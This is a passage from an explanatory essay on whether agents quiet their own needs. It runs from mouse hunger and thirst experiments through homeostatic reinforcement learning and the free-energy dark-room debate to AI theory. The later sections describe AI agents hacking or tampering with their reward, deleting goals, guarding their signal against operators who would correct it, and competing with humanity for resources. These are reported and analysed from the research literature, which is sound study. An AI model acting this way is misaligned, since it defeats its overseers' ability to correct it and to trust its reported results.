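The second group's results are also a problem for the simplest drive-reduction theory, in which any fall in drive reinforces whatever came before it. Every five-second burst of hunger ended in a drop, so the mice should have learned to press without food. Either the drop was too small to reinforce pressing, or relief has to come from something the animal does afterwards.

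Flavours gave a similar result. Chen and colleagues offered mice two calorie-free gels, strawberry and orange, to find out which each mouse liked less. Over four days, they gave each mouse that gel after half an hour of hunger stimulation, and the other gel after none. The mice then preferred the gel they had originally liked less. Betley's mice had learned to avoid flavours they tasted during stimulation, whereas Chen's learned to prefer flavours that followed it. Chen and colleagues argue that giving food after stimulation is closer to an ordinary meal, because hunger neurons naturally fall silent when food appears. They accept, though, that unpleasant hunger may still help animals search for food and learn where it is.

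Bacharach and colleagues offer a way to reconcile the two sets of results. They found that activating hunger neurons did not by itself cause a sustained release of dopamine in the nucleus accumbens, but it made the dopamine response to food much larger. It did not do this for a plastic tube, and it reduced the response to cocaine. Silencing the hunger neurons in food-restricted mice shrank the dopamine response to food. They conclude that hunger is unpleasant on its own but makes eating much more rewarding.

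They also traced part of the mechanism. Dopamine cells normally receive inhibitory inputs, and activating the hunger neurons cut the rate of these inputs by about half, from 1.32 to 0.62 per second. The cells were then readier to respond when food arrived. This seems to fit Toates's idea that a need raises the value of food much better than it fits Hull's general drive, which should have made the mice more responsive to everything.

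### Thirst, and a lever that stops it

To test whether an animal would quiet its own need signal, an experimenter has to let the animal turn it off. Betley's group and Chen's both tried this with hunger. In Chen's experiment, a laser continuously stimulated hunger neurons, and each lever press stopped it for 20 seconds. Chen's mice did not learn to press the lever, even though Betley's mice avoided places where the same neurons were active.

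The results for thirst were different. In *The Forebrain Thirst Circuit Drives Drinking through Negative Reinforcement*, Leib, Zimmerman and colleagues (2017) stimulated cells that normally respond when the body is short of water. Mice pressed a lever that paused the stimulation and largely ignored a dummy lever. The researchers repeated the result with cells in three connected brain areas. Neuroscience News' *Uncovering the Neurons That Drive Thirst* describes separate work at Stanford University that also supports drive reduction, at least for thirst.

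| Test | Hunger neurons | Thirst neurons |
|---|---|---|
| Laser on while food or water is available | Mice eat a great deal | Mice drink a great deal |
| Laser on for an hour, then off before food or water arrives | Mice still eat a great deal | Mice drink no more than usual |
| Lever that briefly stops the laser | Mice do not learn to press it | Mice press it |

The middle row may explain the bottom one. The effect of hunger neurons outlasts their activity by tens of minutes, so a 20-second pause might bring no relief that a mouse could notice. Thirst ends almost as soon as the laser stops, so pressing the lever brings relief at once. If so, mice may dislike hunger as much as thirst but have no way to stop it quickly enough. This is still a guess, because Chen and colleagues did not test longer pauses.

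Berridge is more sceptical that either signal is unpleasant. He points out that lasers may drive these cells in extreme or unnatural ways, and that a different pattern of stimulation might cause drinking without distress. Experiments could yet show this, but Leib's mice worked to reduce a need signal, with no food, drink or pleasant taste as a reward. That behaviour is the hardest to explain with incentive theory.

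This is the clearest case of an animal using signal relief, and it supports part of the go-quiet hypothesis. Mice learned to stop an unpleasant signal when they had a quick and easy way to do it. But the thirst was artificial, so stopping it did them no harm. Nobody offered a dehydrated mouse a choice between the lever and a drink, which would have shown whether mice prefer stopping the signal to getting the water they need to survive. The experiments also didn't record whether the mice settled down or turned to something else once the signal had stopped.

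### The part of Hull's theory that survives

The thirst-lever experiment and Betley's neuron-silencing experiments are good evidence that relief from an unpleasant state can reinforce behaviour, as Hull claimed. Hull was also right that the brain can learn from a change in the signal before the body's need has changed.

The evidence contradicts his larger claim that every reward is a relief of this kind. *AgRP neuron activity enhances reward-related consummatory behaviors during energy deficit in mice* (Cassano, Barrile and colleagues, 2025) provides a recent example with saccharin, the sweetener that had already been a problem for Hull. Well-fed mice given a bottle of water and a bottle of saccharin overnight chose saccharin for about 85% of what they drank, so they enjoyed sweetness without being short of food. Another group, whose food was cut to 40% of normal, drank more and more saccharin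 over the following days. Activating the hunger neurons had the same effect in well-fed mice, and silencing them in underfed mice weakened the effect.

Saccharin contains no energy, so drinking it did not correct the underfed mice's deficit. A Hullian could suppose that a sweet taste briefly silences the hunger neurons, as the sight of food does. That may explain some of the extra drinking, but not why the well-fed mice drank saccharin at all.

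Modern theories tend to treat relief as one reward among others. Rolls (2025), in *Emotion, Motivation, Reasoning, and How Their Brain Systems Are Related*, defines motivation as a state in which an animal acts to obtain rewards it anticipates or to avoid punishers. He treats ending something unpleasant and receiving something good as separate kinds of reinforcement, and distinguishes both from habit. Early in training, an animal that has eaten its fill of a food will not work for more of it. After enough practice, it may keep pressing the lever even when it has no appetite left, because the sight of the lever now triggers the response.

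Whether an animal has a reason to quiet a goal therefore depends on what kind of motive it is. A mouse that finds thirst unpleasant benefits from switching it off, but a mouse drawn to sugar gains nothing from making sugar unattractive unless the wanting is itself unpleasant. Chen's mice worked to increase their appetite when they had learned that food came with it.

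## Mathematical models in which reward is relief of a need

In reinforcement learning, a designer normally chooses the reward. In *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability*, Keramati and Gutkin (2014) asked where an animal's reward comes from and answered, as Hull had, that reward is a fall in drive. Their model is useful for testing the go-quiet hypothesis because it assumes the first step, that relief motivates the agent, and we can then calculate what such an agent would do next.

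### Reward as a fall in drive

The model describes the body as a list of levels, such as blood sugar, temperature and water. Each level *h* has an ideal value, its setpoint *s*. Drive is the distance between the body's present state and its setpoints:

*D* = (|*s*₁ − *h*₁|ⁿ + |*s*₂ − *h*₂|ⁿ + …)^(1/*m*)

The constants *n* and *m* control how steeply drive rises. If both are 2, *D* is ordinary straight-line distance. The reward for a step is the drive before it minus the drive after it:

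*r*₁ = *D*₀ − *D*₁

When reward equals the drop in drive, a meal that lowers drive from 4 to 1 gives a reward of 3, and a day without food that raises it back to 4 gives a reward of −3.

Keramati and Gutkin show that the model matches several facts about appetite if *n* is greater than *m* and both are above 1. Suppose *n* is 4 and *m* is 2. With a single need, drive is the square of the distance from the setpoint. Reducing a shortfall from 3 to 2 earns a reward of 9 − 4 = 5, but reducing it from 1 to 0 earns only 1, so the same mouthful is worth more to a hungrier animal. Eating too much is punishing. An animal that goes from 1 below its setpoint to 2 above it earns 1 − 4 = −3.

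The model also differs from Hull's in how needs combine. Food that removes a shortfall of 2 gives a reward of 4 if the animal has no other need, but only about 1.7 if it is equally short of water. In Hull's theory, thirst added to the general drive, which should have made a hungry rat work harder for food. Keramati and Gutkin cite evidence that needs interact as their model predicts, such as the finding that hunger inhibits sexual behaviour.

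### Why maximising relief keeps the body stable

Keramati and Gutkin proved that if an animal discounts future rewards, the behaviour that earns the most reward is also the behaviour that keeps the body closest to its setpoints over time. The proof takes a few lines. Written out, the discounted total is

*G* = (*D*₀ − *D*₁) + γ(*D*₁ − *D*₂) + γ²(*D*₂ − *D*₃) + …

Every drive after the first appears twice, as a loss in one step and as a slightly discounted gain in the next. For example, *D*₁ contributes −*D*₁ + γ*D*₁, which is −(1 − γ)*D*₁. Collecting the terms for a path that ends at the setpoint gives

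*G* = *D*₀ − (1 − γ)(*D*₁ + γ*D*₂ + γ²*D*₃ + …)

The second bracket is the total discounted deviation from the setpoint. The starting drive *D*₀ is fixed, so the only way to raise *G* is to reduce that deviation.

Three animals that start with a drive of 4 and a discount factor of 0.9 illustrate the result:

| Drive at each step | Rewards | Total deviation | Discounted reward | Reward without discounting |
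|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4, 0 | 4 | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| 4, 2, 0 | 2, then 2 | 2 | 2 + 0.9 × 2 = 3.8 | 4 |
| 4, 6, 0 | −2, then 6 | 6 | −2 + 0.9 × 6 = 3.4 | 4 |

The third animal gets hungrier before it eats, and with discounting, this detour lowers its total reward. Without discounting, the intermediate drives cancel, and the total is the starting drive minus the final drive. The detour would then have no effect on the total, even if it nearly starved the animal.

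Keramati and Gutkin conclude that animals need to discount the future to stay healthy, which is true if an animal's reward is the change in its drive. An animal that suffered in proportion to its drive at every moment would avoid the detour without any discounting. Even with discounting, a patient agent gains little by taking the direct path. With a discount factor of 0.99, the three paths yield 4, 3.98 and 3.94.

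### The cap on total relief

The formula subtracts a quantity that cannot be negative from *D*₀, the drive the agent started with, so no behaviour can bring more relief than *D*₀. The best plan is to go straight to the setpoint and stay there.

In the original model, an agent's internal state stays fixed while it does nothing. Laurencon, Ségerie and colleagues point out in *Continuous Homeostatic Reinforcement Learning for Self-Regulated Autonomous Agents* (2021) that such an agent has to reach its setpoint only once and need never act again. This is the purest form of the prediction that agents go quiet once their needs are met, and it depends on a body that uses nothing up. They gave their agent needs that change by themselves, proved the theorem again for continuous time, and found that the agent had to keep acting. Laurencon, Bhargava and colleagues ran a simulation in *Continuous Time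 Continuous Space Homeostatic Reinforcement Learning (CTCS-HRRL)* (2024) that put an agent with almost empty stores in a square containing two resources. By 14,000 steps, it had learned to walk directly to the resources when its stores ran down.

Growing needs give the agent more to do but do not raise the cap, because the growth counts as negative reward. If hunger rises by 2 and a meal then removes that increase, the agent's net reward is −2 + 0.9 × 2 = −0.2. If a designer rewarded the meal without penalizing the hunger, there would be no cap, and the agent could gain reward indefinitely by getting hungry and eating.

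The cap matters most for an agent that can tamper with its own needs. The model calculates reward from the recorded level of each need, so resetting the record gives as much reward as a meal that fully satisfies the need at once. In the example above, a reset takes drive from 4 to 0 in one step and gives a reward of 4, while eating real food takes two steps and gives 3.8. The agent therefore prefers the reset, but only slightly, and it can get the reward of 4 only once.

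Suppose the same agent also has a task that gives a reward of 1 after ten steps, which is worth about 0.35 at the start. If its needs stay at zero after a reset, resetting them and then idling yields 4, while resetting them and then doing the task yields 4.35, so the agent does best by doing both. If it instead had a button that gave a reward of 1 at every step forever, leaving the button for ten steps to do the task would lose it about 6.5, far more than the task is worth. Uncapped reward can therefore give the agent a reason to give up a task that is worth something to it, but capped relief does not.

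Metoyer works out when this holds if needs keep growing. An agent that never finishes its task can earn at most its starting drive, so if some way of finishing earns more in total, the best policy finishes. In Metoyer's study, three needs start at 0.5 and drive is the sum of their squares, so finishing has to earn more than 0.75. Finishing may not earn that much if needs grow quickly, because they build up while the agent works. Metoyer calculated the return for 200 layouts of a puzzle with a key and a locked door, with each need growing by 1/20 per step. The shortest solution earned 0.75 or less in 35 layouts. A longer solution, in which the agent dropped the key and picked it up again to relieve a need, earned more than 0.75 in all 200. A learning agent may still not find the best policy, and most of the agents Metoyer trained with a reset action did not.

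### Hull's problems that the model solves

Hull's theory had trouble explaining why animals act before they have a need. In one experiment, researchers gave animals a daily injection of alcohol, which lowers body temperature, after a distinctive cue. The drop in temperature shrank over eight days. On the ninth day the animals got the cue without the alcohol, and their temperature rose above normal. They had learned to warm up in advance. In Keramati and Gutkin's simulation of this experiment, the agent learned to do the same because a small rise beforehand led to less total deviation from normal temperature than the full drop did. An agent that tries to minimize its total drive over time can therefore have good reason to increase its drive now.

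The second problem is to explain learned reward, such as why money, or a light that predicts food, becomes attractive when it relieves no need. Hull derived learned rewards from their regular pairing with primary ones, so Keramati and Gutkin are unfair to say that he could not explain them. Their model does supply a mechanism, in which the prediction errors of reinforcement learning pass the value of food back to whatever predicts it.

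The third is that food delivered into a vein reduces need but is not rewarding. Keramati and Gutkin suppose that an animal uses taste and smell to estimate how much a food will reduce its drive, and that the reward depends on this estimate. Food in a vein has no taste, so the estimate is zero. They used the same idea to reproduce the results of an experiment in which thirsty animals learned to peck a key for water, and the water was then moved to a new key. Animals that got the water by mouth switched keys and pecked until they had drunk enough, but those that got it through a tube into the stomach never took up the new key.

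This solution has two problems. Miller and Kessen's rats did learn a maze for milk delivered by tube, so untasted food is sometimes rewarding. And in the model, saccharin appeals to an animal because the animal mistakenly overestimates how much sweet food will relieve its need. An animal that corrected this estimate would lose interest in saccharin, but the underfed mice in Cassano's experiment drank more of it as the days went by. The mistake could be innate, but the model's guarantee that the body stays stable holds only when the animal's estimates are right on average.

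Keramati and Gutkin give very tasty food a bonus, *T*, that does not depend on drive. Their simulated agent then overeats and settles above its setpoint. They also show that if drive is the squared deviation from the setpoint, a bonus of *T* on a portion of size *K* has the same effect as raising the setpoint by *T*/(2*K*). For example, a bonus of 2 on a portion of 1 is equivalent to raising the setpoint by 1. An observer who saw only the overeating could not tell whether the agent enjoyed the food or needed more of it.

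The basic model also fails to predict that Chen's mice would press a lever to make themselves hungry and then eat. In the model, a burst of hunger followed by a meal is a small net loss, like the −0.2 above. A large enough bonus for eating would make the total positive, but then the bonus would motivate the mouse instead of relief.

### Exploration and the later versions

Keramati and Gutkin acknowledge that their theory covers only rewards that a bodily system regulates, and they leave novelty and social rewards as a challenge for future work. Their agent will explore to find food, but once its needs are met, it has no reason to do what Butler's monkeys did and look out of a window.

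*Linking Homeostasis to Reinforcement Learning* (Yoshida, Sprekeler and Gutkin, 2025), a review of the work since then, suggests combining the model with the curiosity rewards that AI researchers already use. This may work well in a robot, but it means that relief is not the only reward. Alternatively, stimulation can be counted as a need, as the boredom theorists did. Metoyer's agent has such a need, which falls whenever the agent sees a new view, but it has this need only because Metoyer included it.

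Other extensions change what counts as a need. The original formula treats a surplus as being as bad as a shortage, so an overfed agent would work to return to its setpoint. *Optimizing Return Distributions with Distributional Dynamic Programming* (2025) describes a version that counts only shortages, so a sated agent doesn't try to reduce its surplus. Yoshida and colleagues report that simulated agents learned to move their whole bodies only because they had to reach food, and that the approach also works in physical robots. They also describe proposals to treat a person's financial target as a setpoint. *Homeostatic Coupling for Prosocial Behavior* (2025) applies the same kind of reward to pairs of agents, some of which can observe their partner's internal state as well as their own.

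These versions make the model more general but also easier to fit to any result. A financial setpoint, like the exploratory drive, explains nothing unless researchers can measure it separately from the behaviour.

### The creature in the dark room

A more general theory of the brain has run into an extreme form of this difficulty. Keramati and Gutkin noticed that drive can be rewritten as improbability. Animals that survive spend most of their time near their setpoints, so states of high drive are rare. If the probability *p* of a state is proportional to e^(−*D*), a state with a drive of 4 is about 55 times less probable than the setpoint, and lowering drive is the same as lowering −ln *p*, which information theorists call surprise. Surprise is 0.69 for an event with a probability of one half and 4.6 for an event with a probability of one in a hundred.

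According to the neuroscientist Karl Friston's free-energy principle, everything a living thing does serves to minimise surprise. (Free energy is an upper bound on surprise.) Critics object that a creature that minimised surprise should find a dark, quiet room and stay there, because nothing surprising would happen. This prediction is the go-quiet hypothesis with surprise in place of drive. People and animals plainly don't behave this way, so either the theory is wrong or "surprise" has a different meaning in it.

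Friston, Thornton and Clark (2012) take the second option in *Free-Energy Minimization and the Dark-Room Problem*, written as a conversation between a physicist (Friston), an information theorist (Thornton) and a philosopher (Clark). Friston replies that surprise depends on what a creature expects. The signals in a dark room vary little, but a creature that expects a rich and changing world will find the room surprising and leave. He compares this surprise to arriving for a football match and finding the ground empty. Darkness does not surprise animals that live in caves.

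Thornton's answer is that this makes the theory compatible with anything. He imagines four camera robots at a football match, all of which minimise surprise but calculate probabilities differently. A pink blob appears in the corner of the picture:

- One expects solid objects and moves around to get a sharper view, crashing into a barrier.
- One expects pictures made of blobs and does nothing.
- One expects texture and wanders through the stadium until it finds a tartan flag.
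- One understands football, recognises a pink elephant on the pitch and flees.

All four follow the principle, so the principle alone predicts neither rest nor activity. Friston responds that evolution determines which expectations a creature has, because only one model of a given environment has the lowest average surprise. Clark doubts this because many species survive in the same wood. The three end without agreeing on how much of the mind the principle explains.

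### Whether built-in expectations save the theory

Friston's reply defeats the original objection, because a creature with the right expectations would leave the room. But the explanation now depends entirely on which expectations the creature is assumed to have. *Information and Efficiency in the Nervous System* (2013) resolves the apparent conflict between survival and exploration by proposing that agents expect to explore and would be surprised if they did not. If "expect" is replaced with "want", the proposal just says that animals like exploring, and it is circular in the same way as the exploratory drive.

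Sun and Firestone (2020), in *The Dark Room Problem*, argue that explanations of this kind are either false or trivially true. A theorist could say that people dance because they predict that they will not stay still, and no behaviour could count against that claim. They compare such a theory to B. F. Skinner's claim that people talk to themselves because they find it reinforcing, which Noam Chomsky criticised for the same reason. They also deny that hunger would drive a surprise-minimiser out of a dark room, since hunger there is entirely predictable and gets steadily worse until the creature dies.

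Seth, Millidge and colleagues (2020) defend the theory by giving it more content. In *Curious Inferences*, they argue that a creature minimising prediction errors over the long term will explore now so that it can predict better later. This mechanism is real, and it might explain why a young animal investigates its surroundings. Sun and Firestone reply in *Optimism and Pessimism in the Predictive Brain* that this argument doesn't specify how long the long term is. The argument also doesn't easily explain why a dying patient would finally take an exciting trip, with little time left to use what they learn.

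*Controlled Optimism* (Van de Cruys, Friston and Clark, 2020) offers the other defence, that creatures expect good outcomes, such as a full stomach, and act to make these expectations come true. Sun and Firestone then imagine a room with an intravenous drip and a thermostat, where every bodily need is met, and doubt that anyone would stay. The McGill experiment came close to testing this. The students had food on request and good pay for doing nothing, and they became desperate for stimulation. Defenders of the theory can add stimulation to the good outcomes, but what counts as good depends on what the creature wants, and the theory was supposed to replace wanting with prediction. People also try to prevent some of the things they predict. Someone who expects to drink too much at a party may bring less cash, although drinking too much would fulfil the prediction.

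The theory has a similar problem with goal removal. If a thirsty creature's goal is a prediction that it will drink, it can remove the mismatch by drinking or by ceasing to predict that it will drink. The second is often easier, so Sun and Firestone ask why the creature would bother to find water. Van de Cruys and colleagues answer that the brain innately gives some predictions about the body great weight, or "high precision". This could well be true of thirst, but people on a hunger strike override such predictions, so the weights must be able to change. The theory therefore needs an independent account of what sets the weights in order to predict when a creature will pursue a goal and when it will drop it.

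## Arguments about agents that can change their own reward or goals

People cannot stop being thirsty just by deciding to, but an AI system that could edit its own software might be able to delete a goal or record it as achieved. Since the late 2000s, AI theorists have argued about whether a capable system would do either.

### The Lebowski theorem

The best-known argument that a capable agent would quiet its own goals is Joscha Bach's joke that a superintelligent AI will avoid any task harder than hacking its reward function. Bach called this the "Lebowski theorem", after the contentedly idle hero of the film *The Big Lebowski*. He made the joke in a tweet responding to a thought experiment by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, in which an AI with the goal of amassing paperclips turns the Earth, and then parts of space, into paperclip factories. *The Lebowski Theorem of Machine Superintelligence*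 takes Bach to mean that the AI would foresee how difficult this is and drug itself to stop wanting paperclips. That would be goal removal, which differs from signal relief, where an agent hacks its reward function to report success.

A serious argument holds that an AI able to turn a planet into paperclip factories could surely also find where its own memory stores the paperclip count. Changing that number would be quicker than building factories, and safer, because people would try to stop the factories. The AI might understand perfectly well that its designers wanted paperclips rather than a large number, but if they had trained it by rewarding the number, it would not necessarily pursue what they wanted.

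Supporters can also accuse their opponents of inconsistency. Many people who fear a paperclip-making AI also think it is very hard to give a machine a lasting concern for human welfare. Supporters can ask why it should then be easy to give it a concern for real paperclips so firm that it refuses every shortcut. The best answer is that a safe AI needs one of a few particular goals, while a dangerous one needs only some goal about the outside world. This makes a dangerous AI easier to create by accident, though it doesn't settle how likely that is.

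### Three ways of scoring the same choice

Whether Bach is right depends on how the agent compares its options. Suppose an agent has a goal of 1,000 paperclips, no paperclips yet, and time for one action. It can make 100 paperclips, set its paperclip counter to 1,000,000, or delete the goal.

| Option | Paperclips made | Counter reading afterwards | Shortfall the agent then registers |
|---|---|---|---|
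| Make 100 paperclips | 100 | 100 | 900 |
| Set the counter to 1,000,000 | 0 | 1,000,000 | 0 |
| Delete the goal | 0 | 0 | 0, because it has no target left |

An agent that scores its options by how many paperclips they produce makes the 100 paperclips, since the other options produce none. An agent that scores its options by the future counter reading tampers with the counter. It does not choose deletion, because that leaves the counter at 0, and if the counter can hold a number larger than 1,000,000, it writes that number instead.

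Only an agent that follows the drive-reduction rule, scoring options by the shortfall it will register, treats tampering and deletion as equally good. If reward is a fall in registered need, tampering and deletion each earn 1,000 points, and honest work earns 100. The agent will choose between tampering and deletion by some other standard, such as effort.

Both tricks work only if the agent measures the shortfall using the counter and target it will have afterwards. If it compares the future counter with its present target of 1,000, tampering with the counter still leaves no shortfall, but deleting the target leaves one of 1,000. If it compares the actual number of paperclips with its present target, both tricks leave a shortfall of 1,000, and making paperclips is the best option. In Keramati and Gutkin's model, a surplus is as bad as a shortage, so their agent would set the counter to exactly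 1,000.

Bach's phrase about "harder" tasks also assumes that the agent minds effort. An agent that counts paperclips cares about difficulty only because it lowers the expected number of paperclips. A difficult plan with a one-in-five chance of producing 1,000 paperclips is worth 200 paperclips to it, and an easy hack that is certain to work but produces no paperclips is worth nothing. Greater intelligence would help any of these agents find the hack, but it wouldn't change how much they value it.

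### Why an agent would protect its goals

In *The basic AI drives* (2008), the computer scientist Steve Omohundro made the classic case against goal removal, arguing that almost all sufficiently advanced systems would protect their utility functions from modification. A utility function assigns each possible outcome a number for how desirable it is. An agent that changes this function changes everything it will do afterwards, so it should judge the change by what its future self would do. In a talk about the paper, *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), Omohundro imagined an agent that loves books but comes to love burning them, through a mutation or an arsonist's suggestion. By the original agent's standards, the changed agent is worse than no agent at all.

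Omohundro uses "drives" to mean tendencies that a system will have unless its designers counteract them, which is different from Hull's sense of the word. *The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom, 2012) avoids the word because it suggests an urge that takes willpower to resist. For example, most adults have good reason to file their tax returns, but we wouldn't normally say they have a drive to do it.

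Bostrom makes the same argument for what he calls goal-content integrity. An agent is more likely to achieve its present goals if it still has them later, so it has a reason to prevent changes to them. The argument applies only to final goals, the things an agent wants for their own sake. The agent will drop a subgoal, such as buying wire from one supplier, when it finds a better way to get paperclips.

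Both authors allow exceptions. An agent whose goals others can inspect may do well to adopt a new one, such as keeping its promises, so that they will trade with it. In a conflict, it might adopt a desire for revenge, even when revenge would set back its other goals, to deter attackers. It may change its goals to satisfy someone who cares what they are. It may also delete part of its utility function that takes up a lot of storage and is unlikely to matter. In all these cases the agent makes the change because its present goals favour it, not to relieve pressure.

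Bostrom's remaining exception, which is closer to the go-quiet hypothesis, is agents that have goals about their own goals, such as a wish to become more compassionate. An agent whose final goal was to have no unmet wants would have a strong reason to delete its other wants. Removing goals is therefore rational for some possible agents, but only if they start with this unusual goal.

The argument also assumes that an agent foresees the effect of a change and judges it by its present goals, which people often don't do. Bostrom notes that they seem content to let their values drift, perhaps because they are unsure what those values are. Some choose to have a child while expecting that parenthood will change what they care about. An AI might let its goals drift just as readily, especially if they were a loose collection of habits instead of an explicit function.

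Omohundro argues that an agent's interest in signal relief depends on what its utility function refers to. He describes a chess-playing robot with a register that records how many games it has won. If its utility function is to make the register as large as possible, it can skip the chess and increase the number, but this wouldn't help a robot whose utility function refers to winning games. That robot would even have a reason to keep its register accurate, because a false record would lead it to plan badly. Omohundro therefore expected most advanced systems to protect their measuring equipment as well as their goals.

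### Agents that control their own senses

Giving an agent a goal about the world is harder than it sounds, because the agent knows the world only through its inputs. In *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, Ring and Orseau (2011) examined what happens when an agent can control those inputs. They imagined a "delusion box" between the agent and its surroundings. At first the box passes observations through unchanged, but the agent can program it to show anything.

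Their agents are versions of AIXI, an idealised agent with unlimited computing power. It considers every computable environment that fits its experience so far, and chooses the action with the highest expected total utility. Ring and Orseau compared four agents that differ in what they value:

| Agent | What it values | Does it rely on the box? |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement-learning | The reward number in its observations | Yes, to show the maximum reward |
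| Goal-seeking | Observations that count as reaching its goal | Yes, if that is quicker than reaching the goal |
| Prediction-seeking | Correct predictions of its next observation | Yes, to make its observations predictable |
| Knowledge-seeking | Ruling out wrong theories of its environment | No |

The calculation for the reinforcement-learning agent is short. Let *P* be the probability it gives to the box's existence, and *r* the average reward it expects from honest work, where the maximum is 1. Using the box earns at least *P*. Leaving it alone earns at most *Pr* + (1 − *P*), on the generous assumption that honest work would earn the maximum if there were no box. The box is therefore the better choice once

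*P* > 1/(2 − *r*)

An agent that expects a reward of 0.5 from honest work will use the box by the time it is 67% sure that the box exists. If it expects 0.9, it may wait until it is 91% sure.

The prediction-seeking agent chooses the equivalent of the dark room that critics of the free-energy principle described. The goal-seeking agent is closer to the robot that wants a high number in its register, although it looks like a counterexample to Omohundro, because Ring and Orseau defined its goal in terms of observations. It is the best candidate for going quiet, since it can reach its goal only once. But it keeps acting after the box has shown it success. Every action is then worth the same to it, and Ring and Orseau's tie-breaking rule makes it take the first in alphabetical order.

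Only the knowledge-seeking agent has no use for constant illusions, because illusions it has programmed itself teach it nothing about the outside world. Ring and Orseau suggest that it may therefore be the most suitable design for a general AI. That suggestion goes well beyond the result, since an agent that wants only knowledge may care about nothing else that people value. In *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011), Bill Hibbard objects that such agents are too specialised to help with the many other tasks people want AI to do. He also points out that Ring and Orseau's arguments are not complete proofs, and Ring and Orseau themselves present them as "statements" and "arguments".

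Ring and Orseau then made the agents mortal by letting the environment rewrite their programs. Suppose the only possible change is to turn the reinforcement-learning agent into a simpleton that always does the same thing and gets no reward. With the box set to report maximum reward, the agent earns full reward for as long as its program stays intact, so it behaves exactly like an agent whose only aim is to survive. It can still see threats to its program, because it needs to falsify only the reward and can leave its other observations unchanged. They contrast this with human drug use, which can dull the senses and the ability to reason.

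The goal-seeking agent has a harder time deceiving itself, since it may have to replace its whole view of the world to see its goal achieved. The paper suggests that it might first look for a safe place to do this, which it could secure by hiding, negotiating or eliminating threats.

### Removing the incentive to tamper

Hibbard proposed calculating utility from the agent's model of the world instead of from its raw observations. Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning*, compare the choice between these two methods to Robert Nozick's experience machine, a thought experiment about a device that would give people any pleasant delusion they liked. A reinforcement learner would plug itself into the machine, but an agent that values states of the world would not.

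The drawback is that someone has to write the utility function, which is easy for chess but very hard for a goal such as making people happy. It is harder still if the agent represents the world in a neural network that its designers cannot read. Everitt and Hutter therefore wanted an agent that treats reward as evidence about an unknown utility function. If a judge rewards the agent for reaching a chess position, it learns that the judge probably values positions of that kind.

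This does not solve the problem by itself, because an agent can tamper with evidence too. In one of their examples, a chess agent is two-thirds sure that losing is worth −1 and one-third sure that losing is worth +1. A neutral position is worth 0 either way. The sensible choice is the neutral position, since losing has an expected value of

⅔ × (−1) + ⅓ × 1 = −⅓

But the agent can also lose on purpose and fix its reward sensor at 1. It will then see a reward of 1 for losing, conclude that losing must be good, and score the outcome as 1. Making itself believe that its goal was easy is subtler than deleting the goal, and any agent that has to learn what its goal is could have an incentive to do it.

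Everitt and Hutter propose restricting which actions the agent may consider. For each action, the agent makes two forecasts of the reward it will observe, one from its model of how the world and its sensors behave and one from its current beliefs about what is valuable. The forecasts match when the sensors are accurate. If the agent plans to lose and rig the sensor, its model predicts a reward of 1 with certainty, but its beliefs about value give that reward a probability of only one-third. Because the forecasts differ, the agent may not consider that action. It can still learn from rewards it has not rigged. In Everitt and Hutter's analogy, opening a fridge may reveal whether there is milk inside, but deciding to open it should not change anyone's estimate, and neither should holding up a photograph of milk.

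They proved that an agent under this restriction chooses actions by its current beliefs about what is valuable, so it gains nothing by falsifying its reward. They also ran a small simulation with five world states and four sensor settings, one of which always showed the maximum reward of 3. An ordinary reinforcement learner always chose that setting. For most parameter values, the restricted agent could choose only accurate sensor settings.

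The proof covers an agent that takes one action and receives one reward, and Everitt and Hutter left longer sequences to later work. It also requires the two forecasts to agree whenever the sensors are working, and Everitt and Hutter had no general method for ensuring this. In the simulation, they calibrated the agent on two situations where they knew its sensors were working. Calibrating an agent this way may be much harder in a complicated world.

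Later work separates the two ways of quieting a goal, which are changing the reward function and changing its inputs. *Designing agent incentives to avoid reward tampering* (Everitt, Kumar and Hutter) describes current-RF optimization, a principle under which an agent judges its plans by the reward function it has now. This removes the incentive to rewrite or delete the function. But if the current function depends on a counter, the agent still has a reason to change the counter, so tampering with inputs needs a separate remedy.

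### Guarding the signal

An agent that tampers with its reward may still remain active. Cohen, Hutter and Osborne (2022) argue in *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* that an advanced agent could come to treat the reward as its goal and then try to control it. In an article for The Decoder, Cohen and Hutter explain the argument using a magic box that displays how good the world is, as a number between 0 and 1. An agent sees the number through a camera and acts to make it as high as possible.

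Everything the agent has seen fits two theories: its reward is the number on the box, or its reward is the number that reaches the camera. A rational agent would test them by putting a piece of paper with a different number in front of the camera, if it would lose little by doing so. The reward would match the paper, which refutes the theory about the box. From then on, the agent would try to put a 1 in front of the camera, regardless of the state of the world.

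The agent would also try to keep a 1 in the camera's view forever. People, asteroids or cosmic rays might interfere, and the agent can always use more energy to reduce that danger. Cohen and Hutter conclude that it would build a fortress around the camera and compete with humanity for every usable joule.

A simple calculation shows how strong this motive would be. Suppose the agent receives 1 at every step, discounts the future by γ, and has a probability *p* of losing the signal for good at each step. Its expected total is

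1/(1 − γ(1 − *p*))

With γ at 0.99, this is about 50 if *p* is 1%, 91 if it is 0.1%, 99 if it is 0.01%, and 100 if it is zero. The gains from reducing the risk never reach zero, but they shrink quickly. At a risk of 0.1% per step, the agent should accept up to a 9% chance of losing everything at once in return for perfect safety. At 0.01%, it should accept only about 1%. A wireheading agent whose supply is already secure therefore has little reason to start a fight it might lose, although a far more capable agent might run almost no risk of losing.

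Patience also matters, since with γ at 0.5, reducing the risk from 1% to zero raises the total only from 1.98 to 2. Cohen and colleagues discuss several remedies, including making an agent short-sighted (myopic), training it to imitate people, making it averse to risk, and quantilization, which means choosing at random from a set of fairly good actions instead of always taking the best. They have concerns about all of them.

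Cohen and Hutter also acknowledge that their conclusion assumes an agent that has no strong built-in belief about what its reward depends on, is willing to experiment, and can defeat people who oppose it. The Hear This Idea podcast episode *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents* raises a more basic objection, that trained systems may not aim at reward.

An agent that follows the drive-reduction rule may still have reason to protect its relief if it looks ahead, because it will care about shortfalls it may register later. After resetting its counter, it has a reason to stop anyone from correcting the number. If it plans to delete its goal and expects its operators to restore it the next day, it has a reason to prevent them from doing so before it deletes the goal. So the prediction that agents will go quiet applies only to an agent that scores its options by registered shortfall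 and either ignores the future or trusts that nobody will undo the relief.

### Whether limited wants fall quiet

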